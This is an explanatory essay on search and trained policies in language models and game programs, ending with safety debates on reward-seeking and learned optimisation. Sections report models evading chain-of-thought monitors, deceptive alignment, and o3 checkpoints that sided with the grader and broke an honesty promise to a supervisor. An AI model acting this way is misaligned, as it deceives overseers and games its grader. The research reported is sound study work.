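A trace could record a careful search even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Chen and colleagues tested for this in four-in-a-row by deleting parts of three models' traces and letting the models choose again. Deleting the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move as well changed the move in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns for the three models. The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but in the remaining turns the model picked the same move without any of the text that discussed it.

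Most of the effect came from the shallow part of the discussion. When Chen and colleagues restored only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the model chose differently in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lines lowered this by at most 2.1 points. These results agree with the myopic rule but are not conclusive, because a model may write "this move looks strong" after following a long line, and the restored paragraphs would then contain the result of the deeper search. A more direct test would replace the outcome of a deep line and check whether the choice changes.

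Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the model's choice in only 0.0% to 1.2% of turns. A proper search would also keep the same winner if a losing candidate were removed, so this result doesn't show that the model ignored the alternatives.

Written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that this happens often in grade-school mathematics, and more often on harder problems, although nothing in the experiment gave models a reason to disguise their reasoning. Some of the work that produces the answer must therefore happen outside the written steps. Serial depth suggests that the text should matter most when a task needs more dependent steps than a forward pass can hold, because the model then has to write some of them down in some form. According to the same paper, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle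 to evade monitors on tasks that require a written chain.

The set of such tasks is shrinking as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models got better at reasoning without writing anything first as their perplexity fell during pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely options. Better pretraining therefore moves some steps from the chain into the forward pass, as happened on a small scale when Qin and colleagues removed a step from their Countdown traces.

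Some architectural changes had the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can do more computation before writing each token. The 50-layer example no longer holds for these models, because the amount of computation behind each token can vary. Such a model could try and reject several options before writing a token, much as the Sokoban networks revise their plans in their activations, and the chain would show only the option it kept.

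## What happens when the results of search are trained back into the model?

Developers can train a model on the good answers found by search, so that it learns to give such answers without searching. The improved model then proposes better candidates for the next search, and the cycle can repeat. This loop produced some of the strongest game-playing programs, and developers use similar loops to train reasoning models. It keeps working as long as search still finds better answers than the model gives on its own and the score used to select them is sound. Researchers disagree about whether the loop teaches language models anything new or only makes them more likely to give answers they could already produce.

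### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the loop expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search and the "apprentice" is a neural network:

1. The apprentice plays games, and the program saves positions from them.
2. The expert searches from each saved position and records which moves came out best.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice's weights so that it predicts those moves.
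4. The expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to explore, and the loop starts again.

A search finds a strong move in one position but, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, learns nothing that carries over to other positions. A network generalises across positions, but imitation can improve it only if it has moves better than its own to imitate, and search supplies those moves.

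The simplest training target is the move the search chose. Anthony and colleagues also tried the share of the search's visits that went to each move. If a search divides its visits 51% to 49% between two moves, training on the chosen move counts the second move as a mistake, while training on visit shares gives the two nearly equal weight. Networks trained on the two targets predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. In the board game Hex, the apprentice network came to match the search it was trained on, and a search guided by that network then won 97% of its games against the original search.

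### AlphaZero's training targets

AlphaZero runs the same loop continuously, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. For each position, its network outputs a probability *p* for every move and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and runs a tree search before each move. It saves the search's distribution over moves, π, which comes from the visit counts. When the game ends, it labels every saved position with the result *z*, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then minimises

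$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ small, and the constant *c* sets the strength of this effect.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search divides its visits among them 30%, 60% and 10%. The second term is then 1.11 nats. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network gave the same distribution as the search, and the difference of 0.21 is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the network values the position at 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, the first term adds (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

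The search is a better guide than the network's first guess because its visits concentrate on the moves with the highest estimated values, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. The paper also describes a weakness in using the game's result to train the value output. A game with 80 positions supplies 80 search distributions but only one result, which can slow this training and so hold back later searches.

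Most of the computation goes into producing the games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play them and 64 newer ones to train the networks. They also dropped a test used in the earlier AlphaGo Zero, which required a new network to beat the previous best by a margin of 55% before it could generate games. AlphaZero can do without this test partly because the rules of the game determine the outcome *z*. A network that overrates some type of position will lose games from it, and training on those results corrects the mistake. A language model that learns from its own answers needs a similar outside check.

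### Training on accepted answers

The simplest version of the loop for a language model is to sample answers, keep the right ones and train the model on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this to written reasoning in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers but no explanations. The model wrote a chain of reasoning for each question. They kept the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and used the new model to write the next set. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original weights to avoid overfitting.

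The model reached 72.5% accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense. This was 12.5 points higher than the same model scored when fine-tuned to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% scored by a model about 30 times as large.

The loop stalls when the remaining questions are too hard, because a question that the model never answers correctly supplies no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the right answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and then training the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. This speeds up learning, but it also trains the model on arguments written to reach a known conclusion.

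The filter can also let bad reasoning through, because it checks only the final answer. The common-sense questions have five options, so a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. If a model reasoned its way to the correct answer on half the questions and guessed on the rest, one in six of the accepted chains would end in a lucky guess, and training would reinforce those chains as much as the others.

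### One round in numbers

Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time and a perfect checker can identify correct answers. Best-of-4 fails only if all four samples are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. If training could make the policy reproduce the best-of-4 distribution exactly, a single sample would be right 59% of the time, and another round of search and training could start from that policy.

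| Rounds of exact distillation | One sample right | Best-of-4 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 59% |
| 1 | 59% | 97% |
| 2 | 97% | over 99.99% |

Best-of-16 with the original policy would also achieve 97%, because the chance of failure is (0.8⁴)⁴ = 0.8¹⁶. Each round therefore multiplies the equivalent number of samples by four, so ten rounds would match best-of-1,048,576 with the original policy while drawing only four samples per answer each time.

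Distillation is never exact in practice. A student that captured half of each gain would be right 40% of the time after one round and 63% after two. Exact imitation of best-of-4 would also reproduce its wrong answers, which it returns whenever all four samples fail. Training only on accepted answers, as in STaR, leaves those failures out, so exact imitation would solve this problem every time after one round.

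The same arithmetic greatly overestimates the improvement on hard problems. If the policy succeeds once in a million attempts, ten rounds of learning the best-of-4 distribution exactly would raise its success rate to 65%. But a real training run learns that distribution from samples, and four samples would almost certainly contain no success.

### The loss for best-of-n distillation

Many tasks have a reward model instead of a perfect checker. For these, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a policy π to match the best-of-n distribution π_BoN with the loss

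$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1. The first divergence is large when the policy rarely gives answers that often win. Minimising it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers and tends to produce a policy that spreads probability over too many answers. The second is large when the policy gives answers that seldom win. Minimising it requires reinforcement learning and tends to narrow the policy to a few safe answers. Sessa and colleagues tested the loss on summaries of news articles, with *n* = 8. Equal weights reduced both divergences, whereas minimising only one did not adequately reduce the other.

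In the reinforcement-learning part, the reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank among the base policy's answers, apart from a small correction for repeated answers. To estimate the rank, the program samples other answers to the same prompt and counts how many score no higher. The logarithm makes it more important to avoid bad answers than to find the best ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.12. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning on the raw score.

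Sampling with a large *n* takes a lot of computation, so they repeatedly distil a small best-of-n, usually with *n* = 2, and periodically replace the policy they sample from with the improved one. Ten exact rounds with *n* = 2 would match best-of-1,024. This saves a great deal of computation, but it optimises against a flawed reward model just as strongly as drawing 1,024 samples would, and for some reward models that is past the point where the true reward starts to fall. BoNBoN, which Gui, Garbacea and Veitch introduced the same year, has the same target distribution.

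### Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards

DeepSeek-R1 and many later reasoning models learned from rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. The usual algorithms sample a group of answers to each problem and make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. One common version, used in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers in its group from its own reward. If one answer in a group of five is right, it gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − ¼ = −0.25. Training then changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage.

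Best-of-n sampling can also be used for training. The program still draws several candidates and scores them, but it learns from the whole group instead of returning the best one. Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR's filter is a simple case of this, with a reward of 1 for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, write the average update for several algorithms in one form:

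$$w(p)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-p)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

Here *r*(*y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *p* is the policy's current success rate on the problem, and ∇ ln π(*y*) is the change in the policy's weights that most increases the probability of *y*. The algorithms differ in the factor *w*, which sets how much each problem counts. In the plain version *w* is 1, in GRPO (the algorithm behind R1) it is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), and in the newer MaxRL it is 1/*p*. For a problem with a 1% success rate, *w* is therefore 1, about 10, and 100, respectively.

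No weighting helps if every answer in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. With groups of eight, this happens 17% of the time on a problem with a 20% success rate and 92% of the time on one with a 1% success rate.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. As Tomihari and Sato (2026) summarise the result in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, training often helped at small *k*, but at large *k* the base model could match or even overtake the trained model. This suggests that training mostly concentrates probability on lines of reasoning the base model could already produce.

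A toy case shows how both could happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem half the time and a second problem 1% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 25.5% to 50%. With 256 samples per problem, however, the base model solves 96% of the problems on average, while the trained model still solves 50%.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the reward-tilted policy, which raises the chance of success on every problem that the base model can sometimes solve. Coverage would then rise at every *k*. If it falls, the cause must be how training approximates that solution, not the objective itself. Rare right answers may never appear in a group of samples, and since all problems share the same weights, reinforcing one behaviour can suppress another. He,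 Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO had a bias of this sort, favouring right answers that were already probable over unlikely ones.

Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer. Tomihari and Sato report that the resulting models could beat their base models even at large *k*. The early results may therefore be due to short training runs rather than a limit of the method.

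Karan and Du came to the dispute from the other side, with evidence that favours sharpening. They raised a base model's probabilities for whole answers to a power α and rescaled them:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^\alpha}$$

With α = 4, three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up with 87%, 11% and 2%. Sampling from this distribution requires a search at run time. The program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects each change at random, with a bias towards more probable answers. Without training or outside reward, this "power sampling" matched or exceeded models trained with reinforcement learning.

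Sharpening each token separately takes much less computation than power sampling but gives a different result. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with B 40% of the time, followed by only one possible continuation. Sharpening token by token with α = 4 picks A 84% of the time. Power sampling picks B over 99% of the time, because the one answer starting with B has a probability of 40%, while each answer starting with A has a probability of only 6%.

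Tomihari and Sato proved that the power distribution is a reward-tilted policy, with the model's own log-probability as the reward. They also showed that as α rises, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's correctness and its log-probability. Sharpening therefore improves accuracy only when the model's more likely answers tend to be correct. A network with random weights stayed at zero accuracy however much they sharpened it.

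They then distilled power sampling into the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using sampled answers to 500 training problems. On 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark, the results were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Token-by-token sharpening | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Distilled | 64.3% | 72.2% | not reported |

The distilled model with the low-compute method slightly outperformed the base model with the high-compute one, but low-compute sharpening alone had already produced most of the gain.

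### Task reward against sharpening

Mittal and colleagues tested the two explanations by running the same reinforcement-learning procedure with two different rewards. One was whether the answer was right, and the other, meant to sharpen the model, was the base model's log-probability of the answer. On three sets of hard competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded for right answers consistently did best. It also had higher pass@k than both the base model and the sharpened model. At run time, beam search and power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on these problems.

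On easier problems, sharpening sometimes came close to matching training on right answers before its accuracy collapsed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded for the log-probability of its answers peaked at 63.5% on the MATH test and finished at 19.6%, while training on right answers reached 66.9%. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The reward is flawed because each extra token can only lower an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 35% and a 100-token answer about 0.003%, so the model learns to stop early. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of the text used in training, the same model finished at 60.0%.

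These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make a model commit to its most likely answers. They bear less directly on what Yue and colleagues found, because the two groups used "sharpening" differently. Mittal and colleagues tested sharpening towards answers to which the base model gives high probability, whereas Yue and colleagues asked whether the base model could already produce the right answers, however improbable. The gains in pass@k are also evidence against that possibility, but only for the values of *k* tested.

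Sheng and colleagues report a larger gap on Knights and Knaves, a family of puzzles about who is lying. Averaged over sample sizes from 1 to 32, the trained model's pass@k was 71.9 percentage points higher than the base model's. Even a gap this large doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of succeeding in 32 samples, but a long training run over many puzzles would produce some of these rare successes and reinforce them.

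A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so whether an ability is "new" depends partly on how many samples we allow. If a user draws only ten samples, an answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in two is effectively new. The evidence so far suggests that short training runs mostly shift probability among answers that ordinary sampling can already find, and that longer runs with a real task reward can produce answers beyond those.

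### Finding good answers costs more than copying them

Sheng and colleagues also separated generating answers from training on them. They saved every answer that a small Qwen model produced during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Then they trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate those answers, right and wrong, in their original order and without rewards. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained with reinforcement learning throughout.

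Training repeatedly on the answers from the last step alone, 0.1% of the total, was nearly enough to recover the gain. On Knights and Knaves, it reduced the gap from 71.9 points to 0.9. On grade-school mathematics, a smaller model needed the answers from the last 50 steps to recover most of the gain. When the Qwen model trained on the full archive of answers in reverse order, its accuracy on MATH rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as training reached the older answers.

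Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of answers, and that learning the distribution afterwards takes little computation. AlphaZero fits the same pattern, as it used 5,000 chips for playing and 64 for training. Their conclusion also implies that anyone with a modest sample of a trained model's answers may be able to copy much of what the training achieved. On two of four benchmarks, a still smaller Qwen model learned about as well from the same archive as from fresh answers by the final model.

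### Harder problems on demand

The loop needs problems that search sometimes solves and the policy usually doesn't. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* generates them with OPT*, a family of tasks such as packing a knapsack or assigning people to roles. One program checks that each step is allowed, another scores the finished solution, and a single setting makes the problems larger.

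The paper bounds how well any method can do as the problems grow. If the best solution is equally likely to be any of *N* candidates, the chance of returning it is at most (*I* + ln 2)/ln *N*, where *I* is the information in nats that the search has gathered about it. With a million candidates, a method needs at least 6.2 nats to succeed half the time.

The tree search gathered information faster when it removed forbidden steps immediately and merged differently worded proposals for the same step. With both additions and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72.8% of the solutions it reached were valid and 10.9% were optimal, compared with 19.8% and 4.8% with neither addition. On knapsack problems, a model fine-tuned on the best solution found for each problem performed almost as well as one trained with help from an exact solver, though the solver's help still gave the best results.

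Training can also use a solver to reward each step, by comparing the best result still possible before and after it. A model trained with the best version of this method, working unaided, found the optimum on 10.5% of knapsack problems, compared with 2.0% for a model rewarded on its finished answer. On role assignment, the two methods did about equally well, but rewarding the finished answer worked better when the model had eight attempts.

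The order of difficulty also mattered. In a puzzle about fitting shapes into a grid, a Qwen model solved 1.2% of the hardest problems within eight attempts before training. Training on the hardest level alone lowered the score to 0.4%, because the model succeeded too rarely to earn enough rewards to learn from. Training on all four levels, from easy to hard, raised the score to 5.2%. Skills learned on easier problems apparently helped the model find solutions to some of the harder ones by sampling.

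### Training for the search that will follow

A policy that gives the best single answers is not always the best one to search with. Suppose one policy always gives the same answer to a problem and is right on 60% of problems, while each answer sampled from another has a 30% chance of being right on any problem. The first is twice as accurate with one sample, but with eight samples and a perfect checker it still solves 60% of problems, while the second solves 94%.

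*InfAlign* (Balashankar et al., 2025) trains the policy for its performance after a procedure such as best-of-n, and adjusts the reward to suit that procedure. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2026) does the same for a model that will read several of its own attempts and then write a final answer. During training, the model writes a number of attempts, the program forms different sets from them, and the model writes several final answers from each set. Only the final answers are rewarded, and each attempt gets credit based on the rewards for the answers written from the sets that contained it. A wrong attempt with a useful idea can therefore still become more probable.

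Hamid and colleagues compared SPIRAL with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same token budget per problem. The SPIRAL model's attempts stayed more varied, and it reached the same pass@k with as little as one-eleventh of the samples. When the models combined their attempts over several rounds, SPIRAL's accuracy was up to 13.5% higher. The two were about equal when each model wrote a single longer chain or when majority voting was used. SPIRAL's advantage therefore depends on the developer running the kind of search that the model was trained for.

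### What compression loses

Distillation turns a search into an amortised rule, which reintroduces the amortisation gap, so the student may fall short of its teacher. It also removes any check the search applied to its answers. For example, best-of-n with a proof checker returns an answer that has passed the check, but a policy distilled from it produces similar answers without checking them.

Like the trained routing network, the distilled policy can't take a new score at run time. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe a robot that plans by search and can add a score for a new obstacle to its existing scores for plausible movement and for the destination, without training a separate predictor for that combination. A policy distilled from earlier plans reflects only the scores used to make those plans.

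Training search results back into the model makes mistakes in the score harder to undo. If a reward model turns out to score long answers too highly, a developer who uses best-of-n can replace it and get different answers from the next query. A distilled policy will keep writing long answers until someone retrains it, and if it generates the examples for the next round, the next policy will learn to write long answers too.

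### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using the loop to train systems on tasks whose results people can't judge directly. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the replies. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly. The person can then use copies of the new model to answer still harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person and the copies together act as the expert, and the model being trained is the apprentice. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the idea in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* on five algorithmic problems, with a simple program in place of the person. They noted that the method resembles expert iteration but uses no external reward.

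The central worry is that errors compound, because nothing outside the training loop may ever contradict a wrong answer, whereas AlphaZero loses games when it makes mistakes. Suppose a question needs ten subanswers, each right 99% of the time, and all ten must be right. The combined answer is right 90% of the time. If the next model learns to be exactly that reliable, and a harder question needs ten of its answers, the result is right only 37% of the time. A model's intentions could degrade in the same way if each round of training preserved them slightly less well than the last.

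Extra checking can slow the decay. If three copies of a model are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller, and it is hard to measure on questions that nobody can answer without the model.

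## Do systems that search carry different risks?

Search and learned policies can fail in different ways, but the contrast is less sharp than it looked in 2022, when Millidge argued that AI safety researchers should treat them separately. A planner optimises whatever score it is given, and more computation can lead it to new solutions. A learned policy tends to repeat what worked in training. But experiments in 2026 found trained policies that adjust their behaviour to fit their estimate of what the scorer rewards. And when developers add search to a language model, the model's proposals limit which solutions the search can reach.

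### Millidge's claims

The Conjecture post makes four claims about safety, which could be true or false independently:

- More computation can take a direct optimiser arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. A planner that looks one move deeper may find a plan unlike any it has carried out before.
- An amortised optimiser stays near its data, because its behaviour in a new situation depends on how the network generalises. The choice of data therefore matters as well as the choice of reward.
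- An amortised optimiser's abilities grow predictably with data and computation, so sudden jumps are unlikely.
- An amortised optimiser can't produce what its data make improbable, however well it learns.

If these claims hold, the two kinds of system need different safety work. Designers of an unlimited planner control only the reward function, so a mistake in it is fatal. Millidge thought designers of an amortised system might be able to instil a rough notion of human values through the data. Extra computation could even make such a system safer by fitting the network more closely to the data. If the data give dangerous actions little probability, the network will too, and the main remaining risk is that it generalises wrongly.

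Millidge illustrated the last claim with a proposal to ask a future GPT model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The internet has no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain. A better text predictor would therefore imitate those guesses better. A weaker model might produce the real solution by generalising wrongly, but improving the model should make that less likely.

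A planner is limited by the accuracy of its predictions as well as by computation. In the comments, Millidge pointed out that small prediction errors compound over a long plan. If an error of 0.1% doubles at every step, it reaches about 100% after ten steps, and examining more plans does not fix it. Practical planners therefore act, observe the result and plan again. The claim about arbitrary departures fits chess, where the rules give a perfect model, better than it fits an open-ended world.

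### Whether reward is the target

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it want reward. In policy-gradient training, the algorithm uses the reward only to adjust the weights, and the policy need not represent the reward at all.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for every sock it puts in a basket. Training may give it a strong tendency to collect socks. If it never presses the button that issues rewards, training never strengthens button-pressing, no matter how much reward it would have brought.

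Turner's argument is about amortised systems trained by model-free reinforcement learning. A planner that scores imagined futures by their reward is different, because it will press the reward button if its model predicts that doing so leads to a higher score. The Conjecture post makes the same distinction. Turner's argument also leaves open whether a learned policy might come to pursue reward if thinking about the scorer helped it score well in training.

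### Objections and replies

One reader of the Conjecture post objected that anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so a system that fits the description isn't necessarily benign. A perfect model of a ruthless planner's actions would be as dangerous as the planner. The reader suspected that Millidge had confused the way current networks generalise with a property of amortised optimisation itself. Another reader replied that the claim does rule something out, since it predicts that the request for a textbook will fail. The claim therefore has content, but its implications for safety still depend on the data. Staying near the data is much less reassuring for a model trained on its own successful cheating than for a model of office emails.

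A second objection concerns reinforcement learning, which generates its own data. Extra computation would mostly be used to generate more experience, and with unlimited exploration the learner would encounter every unwanted solution that a planner could find. To keep its behaviour predictable, someone would have to remove those solutions from the data, which might be as hard as removing them from a search.

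A defender of Millidge can reply that real training is finite and reinforces only what the policy tries. If a harmful strategy appears once in a million attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of including it. This protection weakens as runs get longer, or as training on easier problems makes the strategy more common.

Training may also produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that searches for options that serve an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns that this objective might match the training reward on familiar cases but differ from it on others. It also warns of possible deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser that understands its situation behaves well during training to protect its objective from change.

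Millidge acknowledged this risk in a postscript, but thought that a fixed number of layers and the lack of recurrence made powerful internal search difficult. One reader replied that nobody knows what architecture such a search requires. Another thought that models must do something close to search to imitate goal-directed people so well. A third answered that rules of thumb can produce the same behaviour. The Sokoban networks support part of each position, because they learned to search but had no general objective that could be swapped for another. Millidge also warned that an optimiser could form across several forward passes, using the written tokens as its memory. Long reasoning chains have since made this more plausible.

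Finally, people can build the search themselves. Readers pointed to AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop to pursue a goal. One described a planner that avoids searching through every small action. It asks a model for a few broad steps, predicts and scores their results, and then repeats the process for the details of the best step. This design fits Millidge's earlier prediction that advanced systems would be hybrids, though mainly amortised ones. Even if the base model is safe on its own, the whole system may not be, because a faulty score can select the model's rare bad proposals.

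### Selection and control

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* makes a similar distinction, based on whether a system can try its options and take them back. A selection process can produce an option, evaluate it, and discard it for another. A controller acts in the world and cannot undo the result, like a guided missile that gets only one flight. The distinction between amortised and direct optimisation depends instead on whether the system applies a rule it learned earlier or compares answers to the present case.

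| System | Selection or control | Amortised or direct |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling of essays | Selection | Direct |
| Trained policy steering a car | Control | Amortised |
| Robot that replans before each movement | Control, with selection among simulated plans | Direct |
| Thermostat | Control | Neither, because an engineer wrote its rule |

Training is itself a selection process, even when it produces a controller, because it tries out weights and keeps changes that reduce the loss.

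For safety, it matters whether a system tests its options directly or in a model of the world. Best-of-n with a proof checker tests the actual answers, so a wrong answer only wastes computation. The robot tests its plans in a model and then carries one out for real. If the model omits a glass door, the robot may choose a plan that breaks it, no matter how many plans it compares.

### Do trained policies track the grader?

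When a grader rewards what developers want, a policy that does what the developers want behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

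Most of their tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as two ways to build a list in Python, a loop or a one-line "comprehension". The method had three steps:

1. Write thousands of realistic documents, such as articles and internal memos, stating that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, using ordinary next-token prediction.
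3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They also had to give the two parties opposite preferences, because in earlier trials with a single party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

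Let *r*₁ be the share of answers with comprehensions from the copy that learned that the grader prefers them, and *r*₂ the share from the other copy. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} \;-\; \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive value means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

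They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The checkpoints' choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the trend was not a general increase in suggestibility.

Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

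| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. Both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before the extra training, so the documents also seem to have made honesty more salient in general. The gap between the versions is therefore more informative than either version's rate alone.

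The experiment resembles the devaluation test on rats. The new documents changed the apparent value of an action without rewarding or punishing it, and the model's behaviour changed. A policy that only repeated past successes would have carried on as before. But this does not show that the model searched, because a learned rule such as "find out what the grader likes and do that" would produce the same result in a single pass. The late checkpoint may therefore be amortised and still treat reward as a target. That combination is consistent with Turner's argument but does not fit the simple contrast between planners and habits.

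The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Models that later receive safety training may also behave differently from the o3 checkpoints. But safety training could hide reward-seeking without removing it, since a reward-seeker has an incentive to behave well when it thinks it is being graded.

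### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training on a wider range of tasks may encourage reward-seeking rather than prevent it, because pleasing the grader works in every environment, while a trick that works in one usually fails in others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

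For example, suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps. A trick specific to one environment gains 0.01 in log-odds for each step in that environment. Reward-seeking gains only 0.002 per step, but that gain carries over fully to every other environment. If the whole run uses a single environment, the trick gains 10 and reward-seeking gains 2. If the run is split into 100 environments of ten steps each, each environment's trick gains only 0.1, while reward-seeking still gains 2.

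An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also lets a policy improve at each approach with practice. It tracks how often the policy reasons about reward, how well it performs with and without that reasoning, and how much of each carries over between environments. If reasoning about reward scores better on average from the start, and carries over at least as well as local skills do, it becomes dominant given enough different environments. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more environments are needed, following an approximate power law.

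The toy model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. The model treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that skill gained in one way never helps the other. A reader also noted that reward-seeking may add overhead without replacing any local skill, in which case training need not favour it. Varied training favours whatever carries over between tasks, which could be reward-seeking or another general ability, such as arithmetic.

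*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that the outcome depends on how likely a pattern was before training as well as on how strongly training selects it. The original data therefore still matters. For example, if a model almost never reasons about graders at the start, training has little such reasoning to reinforce.

### How predictable are learned policies?

Behaviour can change a great deal during training and still follow a regular pattern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast behaviour after reinforcement learning from the checkpoint before it. A behaviour's prevalence in that checkpoint was informative, but it could change dramatically during training. Forecasts improved when the researchers combined prevalence with selective advantage, which is how far answers showing the behaviour scored above average. A similar equation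 predicted gains in reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

Predictable growth can still look sudden. Suppose a behaviour starts in one answer in 1,000 and each batch of training adds 0.1 to its log-odds. It takes 47 batches to reach 10% of answers, and only 44 more to reach 90%. After 20 batches it still appears in fewer than 1% of answers, and someone who had seen only those batches would probably dismiss it.

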